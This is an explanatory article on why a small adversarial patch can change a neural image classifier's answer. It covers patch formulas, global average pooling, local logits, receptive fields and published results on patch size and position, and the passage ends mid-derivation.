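# Why a perturbation in one region of an image can override the rest for a neural classifier

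## What is a localised adversarial perturbation, and how does a classifier reach its answer?

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. The leading classifiers are neural networks, which learn to score images from labelled examples, very often from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a classifier return a wrong label. A localised perturbation is confined to one region of the image and is usually called an adversarial patch.

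In the best-known demonstration, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017, *Adversarial Patch*) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table and gave the image to VGG16, a widely used network from the University of Oxford. VGG16 classified it as "banana" with 97% confidence. They then placed a small sticker beside the banana, without covering it, and VGG16 classified the new photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker was printed on an ordinary colour printer, and the method for designing it requires no knowledge of the scene where it will be placed.

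### The patched image

A digital picture x is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually on a scale from 0 to 1. To describe a patch we need two more grids of the same size. The mask M holds a 1 at every pixel inside the chosen region and a 0 everywhere else, and p holds the pixel values of the patch. The patched image is then

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Outside the region M is 0, the second term vanishes, and x′ equals x exactly. Inside the region M is 1 and only p remains, so a tabletop pixel with the value 0.6 takes whatever value the patch has at that spot and leaves no trace. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, use the same formula and stress that their pattern replaces the pixels underneath and is not added to them. They also keep the pattern off the main object. Later work on defences is less restrictive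 about position: Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, let the region lie anywhere, even on top of the object, and let the pixels inside it take any valid value. A patch that hides the banana poses no great puzzle, of course. The interesting cases are those in which the banana stays in full view.

The formula is exact for a patch pasted in by software but approximate for a sticker on a real table, since the camera, the light and a slight shadow can alter pixels outside the sticker.

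Unlike localised perturbations, the adversarial perturbations first studied spread over the whole image and were too faint to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible perturbation can make a network misclassify an image. For this kind of change, the formula is x′ = x + δ, where no entry of δ exceeds a small limit ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

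Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as many small changes adding up. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have an average size of m. If every input shifts by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative, then every shift raises the score, and the total rise is ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with an ε of 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the score rises by about 10.5, although the average input contributes only 0.00007. Real networks are not plain weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint perturbation that misleads a network on most natural images.

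A patch confines the change to a small area but doesn't keep it faint. A square of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of that same picture and contains 7,500 colour values. In an 8-bit file, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Moving every value in the picture by one step makes a total change of 150,528 steps. The largest possible change to the 7,500 values in the square totals between 960,000 and 1.9 million steps, depending on what the square showed before. The patch can therefore be a much larger change in total, even though it leaves 95% of the pixels alone.

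The size of the change does not fully explain the patch's effect. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted into the same square, could alter the pixels by a comparable amount, but when Brown and colleagues used such a photograph as a control, it was far less effective than the optimised patch.

Researchers still study the two kinds of perturbation separately. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, a survey by Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), distinguishes them as global and local, and notes that local ones sacrifice stealth because they must be large in magnitude to succeed. Theorists still work on the faint, global kind, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) treats patches as a separate threat model and finds no earlier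 neural network verification method specialised for them.

### From pixels to a label

Most early patch experiments used convolutional networks. ResNet-50 is a convenient example to follow. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it, and many later patch studies use it.

The basic part of the network is the filter, a small grid of weights. The network lays the filter over one spot in the picture, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. It repeats this at regular intervals across the picture. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large number where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, and zero over a plain surface. Training on many labelled pictures adjusts the weights until the network's final answers are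 mostly right.

One layer contains many filters, and each produces its own grid of results. Stacked, these grids form a feature map, in which every position has a vector with one number from each filter. The next layer applies its filters to this map instead of to the raw pixels, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to combinations of those. In later layers, the map gets coarser and its vectors get longer. ResNet-50 starts from 224 by 224 pixels and passes through maps of 112, 56, 28 and 14 positions a side. The last map has 7 by 7 positions, which gives 49 vectors of 2,048 numbers each. Each of these vectors is a local feature.

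The receptive field of a local feature is the set of all input pixels that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as 212 pixels for VGG16 and 483 for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 field is more than twice as wide as the picture, so a patch in one corner can reach all 49 local features. However, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the pixels with an appreciable effect occupy only a fraction of the receptive field.

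To reach one answer, ResNet-50 combines the 49 local feature vectors by global average pooling. It adds them together and divides by 49, which leaves a single vector of 2,048 numbers for the whole image. The average is the same whatever order the vectors are in, so it doesn't record where each feature was.

This loss of position is deliberate. Before Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) proposed global average pooling in *Network In Network*, classifiers usually turned the whole feature map into one long list and fed it to fully connected layers, in which every output has a separate weight for every input. Such layers have so many weights that they tend to memorise the training pictures. Averaging has no weights to fit, and it makes the answer less sensitive to shifts of the object within the frame. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Lin and colleagues measured an error of 10.41% with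 average pooling and 11.59% with a fully connected layer, which fell to 10.88% when they added a standard remedy against memorising. Modern classifiers still use average pooling widely, according to *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026).

Two short steps remain. A final layer holds 2,048 weights for each class. It multiplies them with the averaged vector, sums the products and adds a constant, and the result is the logit of that class, its raw score. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

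P(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000)]

The probabilities must add up to 1, so a class's probability can fall even if its logit stays the same. Suppose that banana has a logit of 12, toaster has 5, and the other logits are low enough to ignore. Banana then gets 99.9%. If something raises the toaster logit to 17 while the banana logit stays at 12, toaster gets 99.3% and banana drops to 0.7%.

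We can apply the same arithmetic to the tabletop photographs. A probability of 97% for banana leaves at most 3% for toaster, so the banana logit is at least 3.5 above the toaster logit. With the sticker in place, the toaster logit is at least 4.6 above the banana logit. The sticker therefore shifted the difference between the two logits by at least 8. We can't tell from the percentages how much of that shift came from the toaster logit rising and how much from the banana logit falling.

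VGG16, the network that classified the banana as a toaster, however, has no global average pooling. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a network that applies 3-by-3 filters, shrinks the map five times by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 window, and ends in the older arrangement of three fully connected layers. The account of averaging therefore fits ResNet-50 and its relatives but not VGG16. Brown and colleagues optimised a single patch against five networks at once, including both VGG16 and ResNet-50, so an explanation based on averaging alone would leave some of them out. But a fully connected layer also adds up contributions from every position, so one very large contribution could tip the sum there as well.

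### The puzzle of the visible banana

The pattern on the sticker is made by an optimisation like training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the pixels of the patch change. They change in whatever direction raises the probability of the target class, the wrong label that the patch should produce. Brown and colleagues averaged the logarithm of that probability over many pictures and over random positions, sizes and rotations of the patch. A pattern that scores well on this measure cannot depend on one particular background, so they call it universal. Karmon and colleagues used the logits instead, and looked for a pattern that both raises the logit of the target class and lowers that of the class the network would otherwise return. Neither objective specifies what a patch should look like, so any regularity in the finished patterns comes from the networks and the pictures. This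 makes patches interesting even to people who don't want to fool a classifier.

The banana is still in the photograph after the patch is added. In a digital version, its pixels are unchanged, and they were enough for a confident, correct answer before. The patch could change the answer in two ways, both of which could occur in the same picture. The evidence for the banana may remain intact inside the network but be outweighed by stronger evidence for another class, as in the example with the logits of 12 and 17. Or the patch may damage that evidence, because a local feature over the banana can also depend on pixels some distance away.

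Researchers have pointed to several properties of networks and patches that might be responsible, and more than one could apply. Pooling may contribute because a few local features with extreme values can dominate an average, a weakness that Xiang and colleagues name alongside large receptive fields. Attention could have a similar effect in vision transformers, newer networks that divide the picture into square tokens and exchange information between all of them through self-attention. The content of the patch may matter more than the architecture, since many of the patterns that Karmon and colleagues obtained look like miniature versions of the target class, with recognisable fur or eyes. A preference for texture would also help a patch if the network gives more weight to a small area of the right surface pattern than to the whole outline of a banana. Brown and colleagues favour saliency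 as the explanation. They argue that training with one correct label per picture teaches a network to pick out the most conspicuous item, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues dispute this claim.

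## How small a region is enough, and does its position matter?

The sticker beside the banana worked in one photograph, which doesn't show how large a patch has to be or where it has to be placed. Brown and colleagues measured the effect of size in software on five ImageNet networks: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at a random position in each of 400 randomly chosen test images and counted how often the network returned "toaster". They made some patches for a single network and others for all five together, and also tested patches made for four of the networks on the fifth.

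Larger patches succeeded more often. Karmon and colleagues, summarising these results, estimate that a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time, even when its makers had full access to the network. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, that is a square about 71 pixels wide. A patch disguised as something harmless had to cover about 35%.

As a control, Brown and colleagues tested a photograph of a real toaster in the same way, and it had a much weaker effect than the patch. At the same size, the photograph and the patch hide equal amounts of the image, so the difference must come from what they show. Brown and colleagues did not test a blank square. They would probably have learned little from one, because they counted only the answer "toaster", which a blank square at a random position should rarely produce.

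### Smaller patches

Karmon and colleagues succeeded with far less area. Their patch measures 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, or just under 2% of the area. They tested it on Inception-v3 and kept it near the corners, where it was least likely to touch the main object. In the main test, they made universal patches for 14 target classes and pasted each one into the bottom right corner of 100 images that they had not used to optimise the patches.

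When the patches were restricted to valid pixel values, the network's top class changed in 78.9% of cases. It changed to the target class in 74.1% of cases, which is about 94% of the changes. The target class reached a probability of at least 90% in only 28.3% of cases. Some target classes were much easier to produce than others.

Much of the gap between 2% and 10% probably comes from the different conditions under which the patches had to work. The patches of Brown and colleagues had to work when rotated or resized, and in some tests on an unfamiliar network. Those of Karmon and colleagues kept one size and orientation, and were used only against the network they were made for. The area can shrink further when the demands are lighter still. Both papers cite an experiment by Su and colleagues on CIFAR-10 pictures, which measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Changing a single pixel, about 0.1% of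 the picture, was enough to produce some wrong label in most of them. Karmon and colleagues report that the success rate fell to between 20% and 30% when the change had to produce a particular wrong label.

In recent tests on newer systems, patches covering a few per cent of the image were again enough to succeed in most cases. *InfraPatch* (2026) tests greyscale patches on a version of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with written labels, adapted to infrared images. With a patch covering about 3% of the image, the target label ranked first in 92.73% of cases. Enlarging the patch to 5% and 7% raised this only to 95.15% and 96.97%. For BLIP-2, which generates text about a picture, going from 3% to 7% raised the success rate from 76.67% to 89.67%.

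The increase can also be abrupt. *TAPDreamer* (2026) studies a robot-control model, not a classifier, so its numbers don't carry over directly. The robot completed 65.60% of its trials with a patch covering 3.35% of the image, but only 3.85% with a patch covering 3.96%. With random patches of the same two sizes, it completed 90.80% and 89.25%, so almost none of the drop came from the larger patch hiding more of the image.

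### Moving a patch

Karmon and colleagues also made patches for one image and one position at a time. They allowed pixel values outside the valid range, which makes the task easier, and aimed for 90% confidence in the target class. Their paper gives two success rates, 79% of 110 attempts in one passage and 75 out of 100 in another. Shifting a successful patch by a single pixel returned the classifier to its original answer with high confidence. The patches also failed on other images, unless a border of the surrounding picture was moved with them.

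The border result fits how a convolutional network computes its features. A feature near the edge of a patch depends on pixels from both sides of that edge, so a pattern optimised for one image may depend on the pixels around it. The failure after a one-pixel shift may have a related cause. Filters move across the image in fixed steps, so even a small shift can change their outputs.

This fragility largely disappears when the patch's position varies during optimisation. Karmon and colleagues moved their universal patches, again with unrestricted pixel values, across the test images two pixels at a time. On average, the classifier reached 90% confidence in the target class at 83% of the positions and no longer gave its original answer at 97%. But in the bottom right corner, the same kind of patch produced that confidence in only 43% of attempts. The corner may be a weak position for producing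 a confident answer.

In the robot experiments, a patch's effect also depended on how it was made. *TAPDreamer* reports that a patch optimised for the upper left corner was nearly harmless when copied to the other three corners, where the robot still completed between 93.5% and 95% of its trials. Patches optimised separately for each corner reduced completion to zero in all four, so the copies failed because they had not been optimised for their new positions.

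*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) tests whether a patch works better over the most salient part of an image, where it should hide the best evidence for the right label and replace it with evidence for the target class. The experiment compared the most salient position, the least salient one and a random one. Salient positions gave a slight gain that was not statistically significant. Testing the patch under the same placement rule used to optimise it mattered more.

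That finding makes some recent results harder to interpret. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, on several networks. ResNet-50 predicted the target class in 4.98% of cases when the patch was at a random position and 4.75% when it was at the centre. The rate was 97.75% when the patch was at the peak of a Grad-CAM map, which uses gradients to estimate the regions that contribute most to a class score. For patches of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, the rates were 8.73% at random positions, 50.52% at the centre and 99.98% at the Grad-CAM peak.

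Taken at face value, the patch's success depends almost entirely on its position. But the published training procedure also places the patch at the Grad-CAM peak, so the low scores elsewhere could come from a mismatch between training and testing. I would also not rely much on the exact figures, because two different transformers have identical scores at random positions for the smaller patch, and on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, a larger patch at a random position did worse than a smaller one (14.62% against 29.46%).

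### A map of positions

A fairer comparison keeps the patch fixed and changes only its position. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) does this on a large scale, and the resulting dataset is called PatchMap. It uses ten existing patches from *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), which were optimised against the older networks AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. Each patch has its own target class, such as "plate" or "electric guitar".

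In the sweep, Kimhi and colleagues placed a patch at one position, classified the result with ResNet-50, and then moved the patch by two pixels. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, this gives a grid of 112 by 112 positions, or 12,544, minus those where the patch would extend past the edge. They used square patches with sides of 50, 25 and 10 pixels, and recorded the label and its probability each time. It isn't clear how much of the full grid their published results cover. Testing all 12,544 positions with ten patches, three sizes and 50,000 images would require almost 19 billion predictions, but they describe the first release as about 100 million.

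The maps have hot-spots, positions where the patch is especially likely to change the answer. In the examples that Kimhi and colleagues show, most hot-spots lie on the object, although large parts of the object are not hot-spots. They used this to predict good positions without querying the classifier. They located the object with a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as background or as part of some object, and placed the patch where it covered as much of the object as possible.

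For the 50-pixel "plate" patch on ResNet-50, the success rate was 0.39 at random positions, 0.32 at the best of four fixed positions, and 0.46 when segmentation guided the placement. Kimhi and colleagues report that guided placement gained an average of 8 percentage points over random placement across four ordinarily trained networks, but the individual results in their paper average 6.5. Position makes a real difference here, though a much smaller one than Kazoom and colleagues report.

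The gain is much larger if the best position is chosen separately for each image. The 50-pixel "plate" patch changed the answer in at least one position for 84% of images, and the "electric guitar" patch did so for 94%. At 10 by 10 pixels, the figures were 69% and 71%. A patch of that size covers 0.2% of the image (100 of 50,176 pixels), not barely 2% as the paper states. This makes the result more remarkable than the paper suggests, but it depends on choosing the best of thousands of positions. On ResNet-18, a 10-pixel patch changed 18% of correct answers at random positions and 27% with segmentation.

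The way Pintor and colleagues made the patches may also partly explain the hot-spots. During optimisation, they moved each patch at most 68 pixels from the centre in either direction, so, ignoring rotation, it never came closer than about 19 pixels to the edge. PatchMap includes positions closer to the edge. The patches could therefore work better near the centre, where the object often is, partly because they were not optimised for positions near the edge.

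### Covering the object and adding evidence

A patch can raise the success rate by adding evidence for another class, by disturbing features beyond its own borders, or simply by covering the object, which removes evidence for the right class. PatchMap cannot separate these effects because it counts any change of label as a success and has no blank patch for comparison. Its rule for placing patches is even based on the assumption that the errors come from covering the object.

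Covering part of an image can be enough to cause a wrong answer. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) placed three plain grey rectangles on each image and used a search program to choose their shapes and positions. The rectangles covered 6.57% of the image on average and reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on 1,000 images from 72.8% to zero. The program could try up to 10,000 arrangements per image, so the result doesn't show what a grey square at a random position would do. But it makes the high success at the best positions in PatchMap weak evidence that the patterns themselves are powerful, because a search over thousands of positions might achieve much of that success with grey squares.

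When Yang and colleagues required a particular wrong class, plain rectangles with optimised colours succeeded on ResNet-50 in only 25.9% of cases, although they covered 18.45% of the image. Patches with textures from the target class succeeded in 97.6% of cases while covering 7.8%. Yang and colleagues conclude that plain patches remove information without adding any. That is slightly too strong, since the rectangles raised the share of cases in which the target class won from 0.1% to 25.9%, and a coloured rectangle adds edges and a colour of its own. But it is hard to explain targeted success by covering alone when the textured patches covered less of the image and succeeded more often.

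Karmon and colleagues' results with corner patches also support this. The object mostly remained in view, yet the network returned the target class in 74.1% of cases. Their study had no blank-patch control either, but it is hard to see how a blank square in the corner could make Inception-v3 return 14 different target classes. In another 4.8% of cases, the network returned neither the original class nor the target. These cases are more ambiguous, because the patch may have disturbed the object's features or added evidence for a third class.

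Pintor and colleagues tested 127 networks with optimised patches and, as a control, with randomly generated ones. A network's accuracy with random patches could be predicted closely from its accuracy without any patch. Optimised patches lowered accuracy more, and their effect was harder to predict. Random patches are not blank, but they cover the same area, so the additional loss of accuracy must come from the optimised content.

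That content often fails to produce the intended answer on a network for which nobody optimised it. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, ran the same ten patches on ten classifiers, using 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. The figures for six convolutional networks, averaged over the patches, are:

| Network | Patches optimised on it? | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target class returned |
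|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 66.62% | 10.45% | 58.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 76.08% | 29.78% | 46.11% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 64.62% | 8.38% | 26.26% |
| VGG16 | No | 78.30% | 46.45% | 11.74% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 82.70% | 60.85% | 7.04% |
| MobileNet-V2 | No | 78.06% | 51.62% | 4.49% |

ResNet-50 lost almost 22 points of accuracy, but it returned the target class for only 7% of the images. At most about a third of the lost answers can have gone to the target. The rest went to other wrong classes, and without a blank patch we can't tell how many of them a plain grey square would have cost. This matters for PatchMap, which uses these same patches on ResNet-50: its success rate of 0.39 is mainly a measure of lost answers, and probably not of images that turned into plates. (Two vision transformers in the same test lost less than 2.5 points, but the patches were not made for transformers.)

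A patch that fails to make the classifier choose its target class may still have raised that class's score. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, GoogLeNet ranked the target class first for 9% of the patched images and in the top ten for 48.2%. A class picked at random from the 1,000 classes would be in the top ten about 1% of the time, so the patches had evidently raised the target's score relative to most other classes.

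Kumar and Agarwal also added random noise to the patched images. With Gaussian noise, the share of images for which the model returned the target class rose from 7.04% to 27.72% for ResNet-50 and from 4.49% to 30.73% for MobileNet-V2. Random noise contains no evidence for a banana or a typewriter keyboard. It probably weakened the evidence for the real object more than the evidence from the patch, which let the patch succeed on images where it had previously failed. ResNet-50's accuracy also fell from 60.85% to 19.65%, but Kumar and Agarwal do not report accuracy with noise alone, so it is unclear how much of that fall was due to the patch.

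## How can one region outweigh all the others in a convolutional network?

ResNet-50 averages its 49 local features and applies its final layer to the average, which hides how much each part of the image contributed to the answer. Applying the final layer to each feature first and then averaging the results gives exactly the same logits and shows each part's contribution.

### The logits as an average

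Let h₁ to h₄₉ be the local features, w_k the 2,048 weights of class k, and b_k the constant of that class. The network computes the logit of class k as

z_k = w_k · [(h₁ + h₂ + … + h₄₉) / 49] + b_k

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Multiplying a sum by fixed weights gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding afterwards, so

z_k = [(w_k · h₁ + b_k) + (w_k · h₂ + b_k) + … + (w_k · h₄₉ + b_k)] / 49

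The constant b_k now appears 49 times, and dividing by 49 leaves a single b_k. Each expression in round brackets is the score that the final layer would give class k if it received that one local feature instead of the average. These scores are the local logits, and their mean is the image's logit for class k. Karjauv and Xiang and colleagues both base their analyses on this identity, which holds for every image, with or without a patch.

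The local scores add up to the image's score only when a single linear layer follows the average. They don't in VGG16, which has three fully connected layers with nonlinear steps between them. Karjauv trained two versions of ResNet-18, one with a linear final layer and one with three final layers and nonlinear steps between them. The three-layer version classified slightly more images correctly (71.4% against 70.5%), but when its final layers received one local feature at a time, they gave the right class for only 16.3% of the positions on the object, compared with 52.8% for the linear version.

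A local feature depends on more than the pixels directly beneath it. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the centres of neighbouring positions, or cells, on the 7 by 7 map are 32 pixels apart, but their receptive fields overlap heavily. In Karjauv's test on a photograph of a spider in its web, ResNet-50 assigned "spider web" to the cells over the web. When a plain mask covered the spider, several neighbouring web cells changed to "garden spider". After an image generator removed the spider completely, the web cells again gave "spider web", but adding the same mask changed some of them back to "garden spider". Masks of other colours had the same effect. This is a single photograph, and Karjauv leaves the cause open, but it shows that a region without any pattern can alter the network's evidence beyond that region's borders.

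### How well the cells agree on clean images

Karjauv applied the final layers of several trained networks to every cell of the ImageNet validation images, then checked the cells that overlapped ImageNet's rectangles around the labelled objects. ResNet-50 classified 80.3% of the images correctly, but only 33.7% of these object cells. Of two other convolutional networks, EfficientNet classified 78.4% of images and 44.0% of object cells correctly, and ConvNeXt classified 83.7% of images and 58.3% of object cells correctly.

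An average can be right more often than its parts if the errors differ. Suppose that an image has three cells with these local logits:

| | Banana | Desk | Plate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First cell | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Second cell | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Third cell | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Banana scores highest in only one of the three cells, but it has by far the highest mean. A different wrong class scores highest in each of the first two cells, so their scores don't add together.

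The 33.7% local accuracy also covers many cells with little to recognise. The rectangles contain some background, and a cell counts even if it only touches a rectangle. ImageNet has no class for an empty wall, so the network must assign some object to it. At least one object cell had the right class in 94.3% of images. Blacking out everything outside the rectangles left ResNet-50's local accuracy almost unchanged, at 33.5%, so the surrounding scene did not cause most of the cells' errors.

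Evidence for the right class can also be outweighed in an ordinary photograph. ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. ResNet-50 classified 7.2% of them correctly, but at least one of the 49 cells gave the right class for 38.9%. This comparison favors the cells, which have 49 chances to be right. Still, the result fits Karjauv's view that averaging can dilute evidence from a small object until competing evidence from the rest of the picture outweighs it.

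### Four cells against forty-five

Suppose a patch changes four of the 49 cells in the banana example. In each of the other 45, the banana logit is 2 higher than the toaster logit, which gives banana a total lead of 90. Toaster wins if its leads in the four changed cells add up to more than 90, an average of more than 22.5 per cell.

A lead of 25 in each of the four cells would be barely enough. The toaster logit of the whole image would be (100 − 90) / 49, or about 0.2, above the banana logit. If every other class had negligible probability, toaster would get 55% and banana 45%. For toaster to get 99%, its overall lead would have to be 4.6, which requires a lead of about 79 in each of the four cells.

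The toaster class's lead over banana in a patched cell can come from a high toaster logit, a low banana logit or both. The final layer has some negative weights, so a feature can lower a class's logit. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can use negative local logits to reduce the evidence for the true class. A patch beside the banana could therefore lower the banana logit for the whole image without changing the cells over the banana.

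The outcome depends heavily on how the network combines the cells. A majority vote would give banana 45 votes and toaster four, however large the toaster leads were. If each cell's lead were capped at 10, the four changed cells would contribute at most 40 against the banana's 90, and banana would keep an overall lead of about 1. Averaging probabilities would also keep banana ahead. With a lead of 2, banana gets 88% in each of the 45 cells, so it would still average 81% even if toaster had 100% in the other four. All three rules limit how much one cell can affect the result, whereas averaging logits does not.

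A network that used the highest local logit for each class as its image logit would be more vulnerable than one that averages, because a single cell could change its answer. Averaging divides every cell's contribution by 49, so a moderate outlier usually has little effect. But ResNet-50's architecture doesn't limit the size of an outlier, because its local features can take any positive value. Training doesn't clearly limit it either. Karjauv describes the training image as a bag of instances with a label only for the bag, which means that training checks the average against the label, not the individual cells. And if ordinary photographs never produce an extreme local logit, training can't correct one.

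### Thin margins

The 22.5 in the example follows from two assumptions, the number of changed cells and the average lead of the others. If k of the 49 cells change, and the unchanged cells favour banana by an average of m, then each changed cell must favour toaster by more than

(49 − k) × m / k

The requirement falls quickly when more cells change or when the banana's lead is smaller:

| Cells changed | Toaster lead needed per cell if the others favour banana by 2 | If they favour banana by 0.5 |
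|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 96 | 24 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

A patch therefore has less to overcome when the classifier's lead on the clean image is small. Neither Karjauv nor Xiang and colleagues report the average lead on real images, but we can calculate the lead for a whole image from its probabilities, because the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A classifier that gives banana 60% and toaster 30% has a lead of only 0.7, while the lead in the tabletop photograph without the sticker was at least 3.5. A patch could easily be strong enough to overcome the first lead but not the second.

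The low local accuracy is indirect evidence that many margins are thin. A cell that scores "desk" above "banana" already counts against "banana" in a contest with "desk", but it may still strongly favour "banana" over "toaster". Wrong local predictions therefore help a patch most when any wrong answer will do, because the patch can build on whichever rival class already has support. They help less when the patch has to produce one particular class that has no support elsewhere in the image. This could be one reason why so many of the patches in Kumar and Agarwal's experiment stopped the network from giving the right answer without producing their own target. Random noise helped those patches, which also fits the formula if the noise made m smaller.

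Xiang and colleagues clipped every local logit of ResNet-50 to between 0 and 5 and tested the network on ImageNette, a subset of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%. Setting just the negative values to zero lowered it by 0.1 percentage points. So on these easy images, the network rarely needs a very large value in any cell, and the right answer mostly depends on moderate contributions from many cells. If a patch produces a much larger value, there is little evidence of similar size to offset it.

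### How a patch's influence spreads

The number of cells a patch changes depends on how its pixels influence later layers. Le and Borji, in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017), define a unit's projective field as the set of units that receive its output. In ResNet-50, a pixel of the patch can influence all 49 cells through successive layers, but not equally.

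Luo and colleagues studied this inequality and called the part of the receptive field with a non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. (Le and Borji use the same term for every pixel that could have an influence.) A simple example is a single row of pixels with filters that add up three neighbouring values. After one layer, each result depends on three pixels, with one path from each. After two layers, it depends on five pixels, with 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. After three layers, it depends on seven pixels, with 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths, so the middle pixel has seven times as many paths to the result as a pixel at either end.

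With more layers, these numbers approach a bell curve, also known as a Gaussian. For n layers with filters k pixels wide and equal weights, Luo and colleagues derive a standard deviation of

√[n × (k² − 1) / 12]

The full receptive field in this simple network is n × (k − 1) + 1 pixels wide, where n is the number of layers and k is the filter width. With filters three pixels wide, 50 layers give a full width of 101 pixels, and the influence of those pixels follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.8. With 200 layers, the full width roughly quadruples to 401 pixels, but the standard deviation only doubles, to 11.5. About 95% of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of its centre, so most of the influence comes from the central 23 of the 101 pixels in the first case and the central 46 of the 401 in the second.

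The proof applies to simplified networks in which the weights of all layers follow the same pattern. For networks that set negative values to zero, as ResNet-50 does, the proof needs further assumptions about how the values and weights are related. In experiments on networks with random weights, the width of the effective receptive field grew with the number of layers to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Layers that shrink the map by skipping positions widen the field, while the shortcut connections of a ResNet narrow it.

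Training also widens the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label every part of street scenes. Its full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field was only about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards. In a classifier for the small CIFAR-10 images, the full field was 74 pixels wide, more than twice the image's width, but the effective field still did not fill the image after training.

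"Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" measured influence with derivatives, the change in an output for a tiny change in one pixel, and mostly averaged the results over many inputs. A patch changes its pixels by large amounts, and an optimisation has selected those changes for their effect, so the patch's influence may not have the bell shape that the paper found.

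### From concentrated influence to a large feature norm

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to fill this gap for universal patches in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*. They noticed that the local feature at the patch's position usually had a much larger norm, or length, than the others. Apart from the constant, a local logit is the product of the local feature's norm, the norm of the class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the feature becomes three times as long without changing direction, its contribution to the logit triples.

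The explanation starts from the change in a local feature. Let h be the feature in one cell of the clean image, and h + d the feature in the same cell after the patch replaces some pixels. Suppose the clean image changes gradually into the patched one along a straight line. Each number in d is then a sum over pixels, where each pixel's change is multiplied by the average derivative, along that line, of the corresponding number in the feature with respect to that pixel. So far the calculation is exact, and pixels outside the patch drop out because they do not change.

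Yu and colleagues then approximate the average derivative with the effective receptive field of the cell. The length of d then depends on how much of that field the patch covers and how strongly it changes those pixels. Cells near the patch change a lot, and the effect declines with distance like a bell curve. This assumes that a universal patch changes the features in nearly the same way whatever the image shows, and that the derivatives between the original and the patched image resemble those of ordinary inputs. Yu and colleagues measured such a decline around the patch in ResNet-50.

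They then ask what it takes for the target class to beat the original class. With w_t and w_o as the weights of the two classes, and ignoring the small constants, the average over all cells of

(h + d) · (w_t − w_o)

must be greater than zero. To turn this into a statement about lengths, they make four further assumptions:

- The weight vector of the target class is no longer than that of the original class.
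- The two weight vectors are at right angles.
- The clean features contribute nothing to the target class and point exactly in the direction of the original class.
- The changes point in the most effective direction, towards the target and equally away from the original class.

Because of the right angle, a change in this best direction counts √2 times its length. The condition becomes

√2 × (sum of the lengths of all d) > (sum of the lengths of all h)

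On a map of 49 cells, the lengths of the changes must therefore add up to more than 49/√2, or about 34.6, times the average clean norm. If the changes were the same in every cell, each would only need to be 0.71 times the average norm. But the influence of a patch is uneven. Let s be the share of the total change that falls on the most affected cell, and let R be the length of that cell's change divided by the average clean norm. Then

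R > (49/√2) × s

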